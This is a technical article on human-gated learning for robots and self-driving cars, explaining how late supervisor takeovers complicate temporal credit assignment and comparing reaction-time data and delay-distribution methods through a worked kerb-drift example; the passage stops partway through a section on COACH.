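# Delayed human interventions and credit assignment to earlier agent actions

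## Why a takeover comes after the mistake that caused it

Human-gated learning is a method of training robots and self-driving vehicles in which the machine acts by itself while a human supervisor watches. When the supervisor becomes worried, they take control, bring the machine back to safety and then return control to it. The session log becomes training data for the next version of the machine. Engineers use this method because a half-trained machine does less damage when somebody is ready to stop it, and because the supervisor has to act only where the machine is weak.

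People usually take over only once the consequences of an agent's mistake look dangerous. By then the agent has taken further actions, often sensible ones, so a training procedure that assumes the error happened at the moment of takeover corrects the wrong behaviour.

### How a machine learns under a supervisor

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. Time runs in short steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, its position, heading and speed and the traffic around it) and chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. A reward is a number that scores what followed, so a crash might bring −1. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal of learning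 as the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step $t$ is

$$Z_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}R(S_k,A_k)$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $R(S_k,A_k)$ is the reward for taking action $A_k$ in state $S_k$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 20 steps away counts for about 82 per cent of its full size. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from a particular action in that state, so the agent has an estimate of later rewards before they arrive.

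Behaviour cloning trains a policy without rewards, by fitting it to an expert's recorded actions and the states in which the expert took them. Each small error takes the agent further from the states the expert visited, and the policy errs again where it has no example to copy. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by asking the expert for the right action in states that the learner itself has reached. Labelling every such state takes a great deal of expert effort, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots.

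DAgger also works poorly with human experts, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explained in *HG-DAgger*. At each step a weighted coin toss decides whether the car executes the expert's action or the learner's. When a driver's steering takes effect only some of the time, the wheel seems to respond late, and the driver starts to drive differently. Kelly and colleagues therefore let the human decide when to switch, which is the origin of the human-gated set-up. The gate, $g$, equals 1 when the human judges the present state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The car executes only the human's actions while $g=1$ and only the learner's while $g=0$. The learner chooses its actions from the part of the state that its sensors capture, and the human may see more. In the test car, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. When weaving between simulated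 stationary cars, the finished policy had no collisions or road departures, a cloned policy had one collision and six departures, and DAgger's policy had one of each. Kelly and colleagues caution that so little driving carries limited statistical weight.

The gate responds to the car's current state, whichever earlier action led to it. HG-DAgger adds expert actions to its training set only while $g=1$, so the set contains no corrections for mistakes the learner made before the takeover. To measure risk, the method logs the learner's "doubt" (the spread among the outputs of several neural networks) when the human takes control, and averages the last quarter of those entries to set a safety threshold. After a late takeover, the logged doubt is for the state the car has drifted into, rather than the one in which it went wrong. Kelly and colleagues accept part of this limit in a footnote, calling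 the method unsuitable for domains in which the human cannot quickly spot danger and react.

Later systems still let the human decide when to take over, but they make more use of the logged interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives two examples. RLIF, a reinforcement-learning method, assigns a negative reward when an intervention begins, so it doesn't need to assume that the human's corrections are close to optimal. HIL-SERL, a system for training physical robots, stores the corrections both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. In both systems, the timing of the intervention affects what the agent learns.

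### A car that drifts toward the kerb

An intervention is any act by which a human overrides or stops the agent, including an emergency stop. A takeover is an intervention in which the human also controls the system for a while. The following case has one takeover, and its numbers stay the same from here on.

A policy controls a car at ten steps per second. At step 100 it steers slightly toward the kerb. For the next fourteen steps it holds the wheel straight, which neither worsens nor corrects the car's heading. At step 115, with the kerb close, it correctly starts to brake. At step 120 the supervisor takes over.

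| Step | Time before the takeover | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 s | The policy steers slightly toward the kerb: the action at fault |
| 101–114 | 1.9 to 0.6 s | Harmless actions; the last chance falls at step 112 |
| 115–119 | 0.5 to 0.1 s | The policy brakes, correctly |
| 120 | 0 s | The supervisor takes over |

The action at fault is the earliest agent action whose replacement, with the agent's policy otherwise unchanged, would have made the takeover unnecessary. The natural replacement is what a competent driver would have done in that state. At step 99 the car was in the middle of its lane and the policy went straight, as a competent driver would have, so replacing that action changes nothing. Replacing the action at step 100 keeps the car in its lane, and the policy continues from there without needing a takeover.

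The last chance is the latest step from which a competent controller could still have avoided the takeover, which here is step 112. Until then, a good driver could have steered gently back to the centre of the lane without alarming anyone. From step 113, the car is so close to the kerb that the supervisor will step in however it is steered. Braking at step 115 is still right, because a slower car leaves more time to steer and hits the kerb less hard.

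These two steps lie 1.2 seconds apart because their definitions apply different tests to the same drive. The test for the action at fault changes a single action and leaves the policy in charge of the rest, while the test for the last chance hands all the remaining steps to a better driver. The two steps can coincide, as when a car pulls out in front of a lorry and no later manoeuvre helps. Some takeovers have no action at fault, for example when a nervous supervisor grabs the wheel of a car that was driving well.

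The lag is the time from the action that caused the problem to the takeover, here 20 steps or 2 seconds. The run-up is the 19 steps in between, 101 to 119, whose actions did not cause the problem.

Nobody watching could have objected at step 100, because the car had barely begun to drift. If the steering leaves it pointing one degree toward the kerb at 36 kilometres an hour, it moves less than two centimetres sideways per step, or about a quarter of a metre in fifteen steps. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar sequence from CARLA, a driving simulator. The car is already out of its lane in the first of seven images, but the expert does not intervene until the fourth. The steering that took it out of the lane came before the first image.

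### Credit assignment, and what a takeover adds

Credit assignment means deciding how much each past action contributed to a later outcome or signal. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the vast number of decisions that led to it. In chess, for example, a player has to learn about forty moves from a single win or loss. When the decisions form a sequence in time, the problem is called temporal credit assignment. Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The failure signal came only after the pole had tipped too far or the cart had hit the end of its track, possibly many steps after the push that caused the failure.

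A takeover is a harder signal to trace than a fallen pole. Physics fixes the moment at which a pole falls, given what the controller did. The moment of a takeover depends on a person as well. Another supervisor, or the same one on a more attentive day, might have stepped in at step 110 after exactly the same steering. Bi and colleagues build this into their model of the expert, who takes over at step $t$ if

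$$p^*_c(s_{t-k^*},a_{t-k^*})>1-\delta_c$$

The left side is the probability of catastrophic damage that the expert perceives in the state and action $k^*$ steps earlier, and the right side is a threshold. The learner does not know the reaction delay $k^*$. In the kerb case, tracing the takeover to step 100 means $k^*=20$, but the log alone fits $k^*=3$ just as well, which would trace the takeover to a step when the car was braking.

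The takeover also cuts off what would have happened next. The braking might have stopped the car short of the kerb, or the front wheel might have hit it, but the log contains neither outcome because the supervisor was driving after step 120. A takeover therefore reflects a person's forecast of trouble, which may be wrong. An engineer also can't read directly from a log which action was at fault, because the definition of fault depends on a drive that never took place. In a simulator, the engineer can rerun the episode from step 100 with the wheel straight and see whether the supervisor, or a program standing in for one, still takes over, but on a road the engineer has to infer the answer.

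### Blaming step 119

Suppose a learner penalizes the action immediately before the takeover, at step 119, and cannot pass the penalty back to earlier steps. The car was close to the kerb and braking at that point, so the update makes braking near a kerb less likely. It does not change the probability of the steering action at step 100. On the next drive, the car drifts toward the kerb as before but brakes less when it gets there, so the supervisor has to take over at a higher speed. More data of the same kind does not correct the error, because each repeated drift leads to another penalty on braking.

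Behaviour cloning doesn't assign blame to earlier actions, so it avoids this mistake, but late interventions still harm its training. Its examples begin at step 120 and show how to steer away from a kerb that is already close. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path and nearly hits a tree before its supervisor steps in. From that log the robot learns to avoid trees, but may never learn to stay on the path. They also trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using three equally large sets of expert data with different intervention delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. The expert was a program, so Zhu and colleagues could set the delays precisely, but the experiment leaves out the ways in which a tired or trusting person differs from a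 fixed rule.

Asking supervisors to step in as early as possible would not solve the problem. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a scripted expert take over a simulated drawer-opening robot at six fixed moments, with the same number of expert actions for each version to learn from. After retraining, the robot succeeded in 42 per cent of trials when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78 per cent when the expert had waited until step 80. An immediate takeover fills the log with movements the robot could already make. The result comes from one task with a known weak spot, and it concerns only how to use a limited supply of demonstrations. Late takeovers also use up demonstrations. On a real cable-insertion task in the same paper, experts who stepped in after an error had to realign the connector and try again, so part of what they demonstrated was the repair. If the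 expert's first movement undoes the robot's last one, the paper's method treats the takeover as late and requests help sooner in the next episode.

### Human lag and communication latency

Remote control adds a second delay. A supervisor in a control room sees the road through a video link, and their commands take time to reach the car. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this latency from intervention delay because latency is more predictable. For example, a robot in space responds with a consistent delay, and engineers can sometimes compensate by predicting what the operator will do.

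If the link adds 0.3 seconds in total to the kerb case, timestamps on the video and the commands would show that it accounts for three of the 20 steps, and a programmer could subtract them. No clock in the system measures the other 17 steps, which include the time it took for the drift to become visible, for the supervisor to notice it, and for the supervisor to stop expecting the car to correct itself.

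### Ways of using a late takeover

A designer who knows roughly how long supervisors take to react can spread the blame over past actions using a delay distribution, which gives the probability that the human was reacting to the action one step ago, two steps ago and so on. A simpler method marks a chosen number of steps before the takeover, the pre-takeover window, as bad. In the kerb case, a five-step window would contain all the braking but miss the steering error.

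Backtracking, a technique from Bi and colleagues, rewrites the last few logged actions before the takeover by interpolating toward what the supervisor did, so that the learner has better actions to copy at those steps. Zhu and colleagues take a window long enough to include the fault and compare it with stretches of driving that drew no intervention, to estimate which actions in the window caused the fault. RLIF leaves the penalty at the takeover and relies on a value function to carry it back to earlier steps. That mechanism comes from *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which assigned credit by the difference between one prediction and the next, without waiting for the final outcome.

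## How long supervisors wait, and why

Any method that traces a takeover back to earlier actions needs an estimate of how far back to look. A designer who sets the pre-takeover window at five steps, in a system that runs at 10 steps per second, assumes that supervisors react within half a second. Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, but most of those drivers were responding to an alarm. A person supervising a partly trained policy usually has to notice the error without one.

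### The parts of the lag

Once an error is visible, the supervisor has to notice it, judge how serious it is, decide to act and then move. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence after a warning, in which drivers perceive the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, bring their hands and feet back to the controls, and steer or brake.

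In the kerb case, the 20 steps might divide as follows. These times are illustrative and assume a supervisor who sits in the car.

| Steps | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100–106 | 0.6 s | The drift grows to about ten centimetres, enough to see |
| 106–109 | 0.3 s | The supervisor notices it |
| 109–114 | 0.5 s | The supervisor watches for a correction, then decides to act |
| 114–120 | 0.6 s | The supervisor's hands go to the wheel and turn it |

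Under this division, the supervisor has already decided to take over when the policy starts to brake at step 115, so the braking does not affect the takeover. Reaction-time experiments usually measure only some rows of such a table, depending on when the experimenter starts timing.

### Reaction times after an alarm

Zhang and colleagues measure the time from a request to take over, or from the start of a critical event on the road, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. They combined 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, which had 4,556 participants and gave 520 average times for different conditions. The overall average is 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest is from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

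Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had to respond. When experimenters changed only the time available, drivers given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Drivers holding a phone or other device were 1.33 seconds slower, and drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a later review, cites the result on available time and notes that drivers with more time also took over better.

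Conditions with longer average delays also had more variable delays, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. A designer who finds short, consistent delays in alert supervisors should therefore expect delays to become longer and more variable when supervisors have less reason to hurry.

Reaction times recorded in road tests are shorter. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California had to file on each disengagement, or switch from automated to manual control. After system failures, test drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average at Google (165 cases) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases). Under the state's rule, companies measured this time from the car's alert, so the figures leave out the time needed to notice a problem. The drivers had also trained for the job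 and had orders to stay alert.

A designer who took 0.8 seconds as the whole lag in the kerb case would look back eight steps, to step 112, and stop twelve steps short of the action at fault. Reaction times from road tests are also scarce. California required manufacturers to state them only in early versions of the annual report, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), an analysis of the reports for 2015 to 2017.

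### Errors without an alarm

Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 come from conditions without a takeover request. In experiments that compared the two conditions directly, drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with a request. Across all the experiments, however, average takeover times were shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because experiments without a request tended to use partial automation, which requires drivers to keep watching the road, so they were already looking when the trouble began.

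Estimates of how much an alarm shortens take-over time also differ. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7 per cent, whereas the 0.58-second reduction in the larger review is only about a fifth of its average time. Both reviews found that people are slower without an alarm. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, reports that basic data are lacking on how drivers react when partial automation reaches its limits, particularly in bends.

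Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how long drivers took to respond when a car's automation went wrong without alerting them. Participants sat in a simulator while the car steered itself round a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the car began to turn by slightly the wrong amount and drifted toward the edge of the road. The researchers varied the size of the error, which they expressed as $F$, the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers timed each response from the start of the steering error, so the times cover the whole delay before takeover.

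On average, drivers took over when the car was still $0.33+0.36F$ seconds from the edge. Subtracting this from $F$ gives the average delay in seconds:

$$\text{delay}\approx 0.64F-0.33$$

Supervisors therefore responded after about 2.7 seconds to an error that would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, and after about 1.6 seconds to one that would do so in 3 seconds. The two-second lag in the kerb case corresponds to an $F$ of about 3.6 seconds. At the one-degree drift assumed earlier, the car moves a little over 60 centimetres sideways in that time, which is a plausible gap between the kerb and a car in the middle of its lane. The comparison is rough because Mole and colleagues used a bend and treated the car as a single point.

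The same driver responded at quite different moments to failures of the same severity. Variation within individual drivers accounted for about 61 per cent of the spread in the predicted margins, and differences between drivers for about 35 per cent. Measuring each supervisor's average would therefore remove less than half of the uncertainty. A listening task that occupied drivers' attention while they kept their eyes on the road reduced their margin by about 0.1 seconds.

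These drivers were probably quicker than a real supervisor would be. Every trial contained an error, though sometimes a negligible one, so they had good reason to expect one. In about 14 per cent of the analysed trials, mostly those with gentle errors, the driver had not taken over when the 15 seconds ran out, so the longest waits are missing from the data. Mole and colleagues also caution that their sample was small.

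### Adding up small errors

For each extra second before the car would leave the road, Mole and colleagues' drivers waited 0.64 seconds longer to act and kept the other 0.36 as margin. Drivers with a fixed reaction time would have kept the full second, while drivers who always acted at the same margin would have kept none of it. One explanation the researchers offer is that people respond to accumulated error, so a small error over a long time counts as much as a large error over a short time. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of takeover research, also identifies models of accumulating evidence as a promising direction.

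Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to supervised learning. They assume that the supervisor has an internal cost $c^*(s,a)$ for each state and action, remembers the last $w$ steps, and intervenes at step $t$ when the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

In their account, a focused expert has a low tolerance and takes over promptly, while a distracted one has a high tolerance and may respond only to critical errors or not at all.

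For the kerb case, suppose that $w$ is 30 and $\alpha$ is 100. Step 100 adds nothing to the total, because there is nothing to see yet. Step 101 adds 1 unit, step 102 adds 2, and each later step adds one more than the last as the kerb comes nearer. The total is 91 at step 113 and 105 at step 114, which is above $\alpha$, so the supervisor decides to take over. The model has no term for movement, so adding the six steps from the last row of the table puts the takeover at step 120.

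Changing the error or the tolerance changes the lag:

- With a tolerance of 50, the total passes the limit at step 110, and the takeover comes at step 116.
- With a tolerance of 200, the total passes it at step 120, and the takeover comes at step 126, if the car has not reached the kerb by then.
- If the policy had wrenched the wheel toward the kerb at step 100, at a cost of 150, the total would have passed 100 at once. The takeover would have followed at step 106, after a lag of 0.6 seconds.

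A steady small error may never trigger a takeover. If the car kept too close to the kerb and each step added 3 units, the 31 steps in the sum would total 93, and the supervisor with a tolerance of 100 would not take over. The model also leaves out errors older than the window, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

In this example, the supervisor intervenes because of the costs of steps 101 to 114, which did no harm, while the bad steering at step 100 adds nothing to the total. Different costs would change the proportions, but the step at which the total crosses the tolerance must always add some cost. If all the cost fell on step 100, the total would stop growing after that step, and the model could not produce a late takeover. The costs that explain when a takeover happens are therefore a poor guide to which action caused it.

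### Waiting for a recovery, and growing trust

A supervisor may also see an error, understand it and choose to wait. Zhu and colleagues saw this in people supervising simulated cars, even when nobody had asked for a delay. Sometimes the expert saw the car slowly going wrong and apparently waited to see whether it would recover. In other cases the expert did not react in time, or took over too late to prevent a crash.

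Waiting is often reasonable, because a takeover requires effort and the policy corrects some errors on its own. A log of takeovers contains only the cases where the policy failed to recover in time or the supervisor gave up too soon. It omits the drifts that the policy corrected while the supervisor waited.

Supervisors who expect the agent to recover should wait longer, so the lag may grow as the policy improves. Zhu and colleagues assume this effect in their experiments, raising the target tolerance as training goes on, but do not measure it. Dixit and colleagues found in the California reports that reaction times rose with the miles a company had driven, which they attribute to trust. The correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so miles driven account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in reaction times, and much else about the testing may have changed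 as the miles accumulated.

Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers chose to take over more often per mile in months when the automation disengaged on its own more often. They interpret this as a loss of trust, though difficult roads could cause both. The faster second takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' review also fit the idea that people wait less once they have seen the automation fail, although practice alone might explain them.

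However, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that, in their previous work, people tended to correct a robot earlier when it seemed more competent, and sometimes when no correction was needed. Whether apparent competence shortens or lengthens the delay on a given task, the delay a designer measures at the start of training may be wrong for the policy a month later.

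### Takeovers when progress stalls

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot that is still learning. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm on three object-handling tasks from the robomimic collection. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them human corrections.

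The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value function, $V^*$, to judge how well the robot was doing at each step. The only reward was for completing the task, so $V^*$ is higher when a good policy would need fewer steps to finish.

People tended to take over after the value had stalled or fallen, and this held for every participant and every task. Progress over the last $k$ steps, $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, distinguished takeovers from other moments much better than the quality of the robot's current action did. The ratio of that action's value to the value of the best available action was nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere, which suggests that people were not reacting to individual bad actions.

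The measure accounts for part of the contrast. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that delays success by one step lowers the value by only 1 per cent, so the values of single actions can differ only slightly. A robot that makes no progress for 20 steps ends up with about 18 per cent less value than one that chose well throughout. The procedure may also have contributed. The researchers say participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow in making progress. If the instructions used similar words, they would have encouraged the pattern the analysis found.

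Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simulated supervisor, which takes over with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another otherwise. They fitted one window length and one threshold for all participants and tasks, and then tested the rule on human data held back from the fitting:

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Share of predictions that were right | Share of real interventions caught |
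|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

A rule based on the agent's recent progress predicts interventions better than one based on its current action, but more than four in five of its predictions are still wrong. Both rules leave out much of what determines exactly when supervisors intervene.

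The progress rule is closely related to the accumulated-error model, because progress over $k$ steps is the sum of the changes at each step:

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})=\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t}\left[V^*(s_i)-V^*(s_{i-1})\right]$$

Both models add up a quantity over a recent stretch and compare the total with a threshold. Zhu and colleagues' supervisor adds up errors, while this one adds up gains and steps in when the total is too low. A robot arm that hovered over an object without making a clear mistake would soon trigger the second supervisor but might never trigger the first.

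### Corrections near the end of a movement

Wang and colleagues analysed a larger set of human decisions. In their experiment, 120 people watched a real robot arm put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and could push the arm at any time. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned movements, some of which aimed slightly beside the hole or at a hole of the wrong colour. The data cover 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, and the analysis uses only the first correction in each episode.

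Participants often waited until the arm had almost finished. The earliest corrections made up only 6.5 per cent of the data, too few for the researchers to analyse separately. Some of this delay probably comes from the task, because an arm heading for a point just beside the hole looks correct for most of its path. That time would belong to the first row of the table for the kerb case, which covers the period before there is anything to notice.

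To find out what prompts a correction, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether and when one would occur. The network used seven features of the arm's movement, computed at every step, such as how directly the arm was heading for its goal. It predicted corrections better than an otherwise identical network given only a standard measure of path efficiency. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision to intervene depends on the preceding movement as well as the current state.

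Their comparison supports that conclusion only indirectly. Both networks could use the path over time, so the experiment does not show how much worse a predictor without memory would have been. It does show that inefficiency alone explains the timing less well than several features together. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved predictions in most comparisons. This need not conflict with the robomimic result, because distance at one moment differs from recent progress and the two experiments used different tasks.

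### Models without memory

Many methods and simulations assume that interventions are Markovian, meaning that the chance of one depends only on the current state and action. The gate in HG-DAgger is Markovian, and so are simulated supervisors that step in whenever the robot's current action is much worse than a reference policy's.

Two cars can pass the same point with the same speed, heading and steering when one has been drifting for more than a second and the other has just swerved around a pothole. A Markovian gate, which depends only on the current state and action, assigns both the same chance of a takeover. A supervisor who has been adding up small errors is more likely to stop the drifting car. To a learner that observes only the current state, the penalty then looks random. A record of the last few seconds would remove some of that randomness, but the learner still couldn't observe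 the supervisor's running total or tolerance.

The evidence does not rule out every model without memory. Such a model is correct when the supervisor reacts to a single, grossly wrong action. The present state may also predict takeovers fairly well, because a car's position near the kerb partly reflects how it got there. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the value of the current action, which is only one of the present signals a gate could use.

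A fixed delay, such as the $k^*$ that Bi and colleagues add, still doesn't account for the severity of the error. In the worked example, the same supervisor, with the same tolerance, intervenes 20 steps after the slight steering error and 6 steps after the violent one. A delay distribution can represent both lags, but only if its shape varies with how quickly the danger develops.

The choice of supervisor model also affects which learning method ranks best in simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks and ranked the methods by final success rate. They repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The supervisor based on progress produced exactly the same ranking as the human supervisors, while the one based on the current action favoured HG-DAgger, and random interventions improved the results of HIL-SERL. The human ranking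 rests on few people and two short tasks, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The disagreement among the simulated supervisors does not depend on that small sample, and it means that a method's rank in simulation can depend on the rule that decides when the supervisor steps in.

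## Spreading blame over past actions with a delay distribution

Spreading blame according to a delay distribution is older than most work on takeovers. Knox and Stone (2009) developed the technique in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* for a simpler situation, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. They called their framework TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

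### Learning from key presses

A TAMER agent receives no reward from the task itself. It fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to the trainer's key presses to predict how the trainer would score action $a$ in state $s$, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already weighed each action's long-term effects. They argue that an attentive person does this and responds shortly after seeing the action, so credit assignment covers only the few moments before each key press.

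In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so trainers could score each move before the next one, and the agent credited every key press from the trainer to the latest move. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. No trainer can respond to single actions at that speed, so the agent had to spread the credit from each key press over several actions.

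### The credit formula

Suppose a signal arrives at time $t$, and some earlier action lasted from $t_1$ to $t_2$. If the person was reacting to the last instant of that action, their delay was $t-t_2$. If they were reacting to its first instant, it was $t-t_1$. A probability density $f$ describes how likely each delay is, and the area under $f$ between two delays is the probability that the true delay lies between them. The action's credit is therefore

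$$c=\int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

The credits of all past actions add up to 1, because Knox and Stone assume that each signal is aimed at exactly one action. They concede that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the formula spreads credit among neighbouring actions anyway.

In the kerb case, the human takes over 12 seconds into the drive, and the bad steering happens in step 100, which lasts from 10.0 to 10.1 seconds. The credit assigned to that step is the area under $f$ between delays of 1.9 and 2.0 seconds.

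### Where the densities came from

A uniform density treats every delay within a range as equally likely and every delay outside it as impossible. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The lower limit rests on a psychologist's measurements of response times in visual search, which led them to assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. They also drew a gamma density, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls away in a long tail:

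$$f(x)=\frac{x}{0.28^2}\,e^{-x/0.28}$$

This curve peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. They gave it as an example and did not explain how they chose its parameters.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network and used a longer range of delays. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, using a uniform density from 0.2 to 4.0 seconds. (Their later comparison gives the lower limit as 0.28.) Agents trained by another eight people with the gamma density scored worse. Warnell and colleagues think this is because trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. The gamma density gives less than 1 per cent of the credit to delays of more than two seconds, while the uniform density gives them more than half.

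Of these experiments, Bowling is the closest to a takeover, because the trainers were reacting to a consequence. But it covers only one game and two small groups, and Warnell and colleagues tried no other densities. Four years later, the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) still described the choice of density as "unclear and largely unexplored". Researchers often settled for a uniform range based on average human reaction time.

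Robots also take time to visibly respond to a new action, which adds to the trainer's delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to train a wheeled robot called Nexi. When Nexi switched actions, its movement took some time to visibly change, so the trainer's signals could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer could see it and respond. A car can't hold every steering command for that long. In the kerb case, about 0.6 seconds pass before anyone could see the drift, and a density based on reaction time omits this delay.

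### Four densities on one takeover

The uniform density from 0.2 to 4.0 seconds before the takeover covers steps 80 to 117. Each of these 38 steps lasts 0.1 of the 3.8 seconds, so each gets 2.6 per cent of the blame, including the bad steering at step 100. The table compares this with three other densities. The gamma curve is cut off below 0.2 seconds and the rest scaled up, following the rule that nobody responds faster than that. A designer might use the bell curve, with an average of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3, after timing this particular supervisor.

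| Density | Steps before 100 | Step 100 (at fault) | Steps 101–114 | Steps 115–119 (braking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.2–4.0 s | 52.6% | 2.6% | 36.8% | 7.9% |
| Uniform, 0.2–0.8 s | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Gamma | 0.8% | 0.3% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Bell curve around 2 s | 50% | 13.1% | 36.9% | under 0.1% |

The densities based on reaction times put about half of the blame on the braking. The bell curve gives the steering error five times as much blame as the long uniform density does, but it depends on the lag being predictable. If the policy wrenches the wheel toward the kerb, the same supervisor takes over after 0.6 seconds, and the bell curve gives that action about a millionth of the blame. The long uniform density still gives it 2.6 per cent. Because the same driver's delay varies so much between failures, a designer has good reason to prefer the long uniform density, even though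 it spreads most of the blame over steps that did not cause the failure.

### Turning credits into an update

TAMER and its successors use the credits in different ways, and the differences matter more for takeovers than for key presses.

Knox and Stone trained the model to reduce the difference between the signal $h$ and a weighted sum of the model's predictions, $\sum_i c_i\hat H(s_i,a_i)$. With the takeover scored as $h=-1$ and the long uniform density, this difference is zero whenever the 38 predictions average −1. A model that predicts −38 for the steering error and 0 for everything else fits this takeover perfectly, but so does one that predicts −1 for all 38 steps, so only data from other drives can distinguish them.

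Deep TAMER instead compares the signal with each past action separately, and uses the credit $w$ as the weight of that comparison:

$$w\left[\hat H(s,a)-h\right]^2$$

Warnell and colleagues expected this to better reflect the idea that a signal applies to individual actions. In the kerb case, it pulls the prediction for each of the 38 steps toward −1, and the credit sets only the strength of the pull. When the same action in the same state has received several signals, the best-fitting prediction is their weighted average, $\sum_j w_jh_j/\sum_j w_j$. If all the signals are −1, the average is −1, however small the weights.

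Trainers with two keys give both approval and disapproval, so these averages differ from action to action, but takeovers are all penalties. TAMER also makes no update while the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. A Deep TAMER model trained on takeovers alone would therefore learn to predict −1 for every action that ever fell within the delay window of a takeover. The method needs some signal for uneventful driving, such as a score of zero for steps that no takeover followed.

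The version on Nexi multiplied each signal by the action's credit and added the results into one label per action. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes the same sum for trainers who give several signals in a row. Under the long uniform density, one takeover gives step 100 a label of −0.026. If a passenger sees the car brake and presses an approval key at step 118, that signal gives +0.026 to steps 78 to 115. The two signals cancel for steps 80 to 115, which include the steering error and the start of the braking. Blame remains only on steps 116 and 117, when the car was braking.

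### A fixed delay and an eligibility trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced the density with a single delay and a memory that fades. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly, without first fitting a model of the trainer. At each step it performs two updates:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

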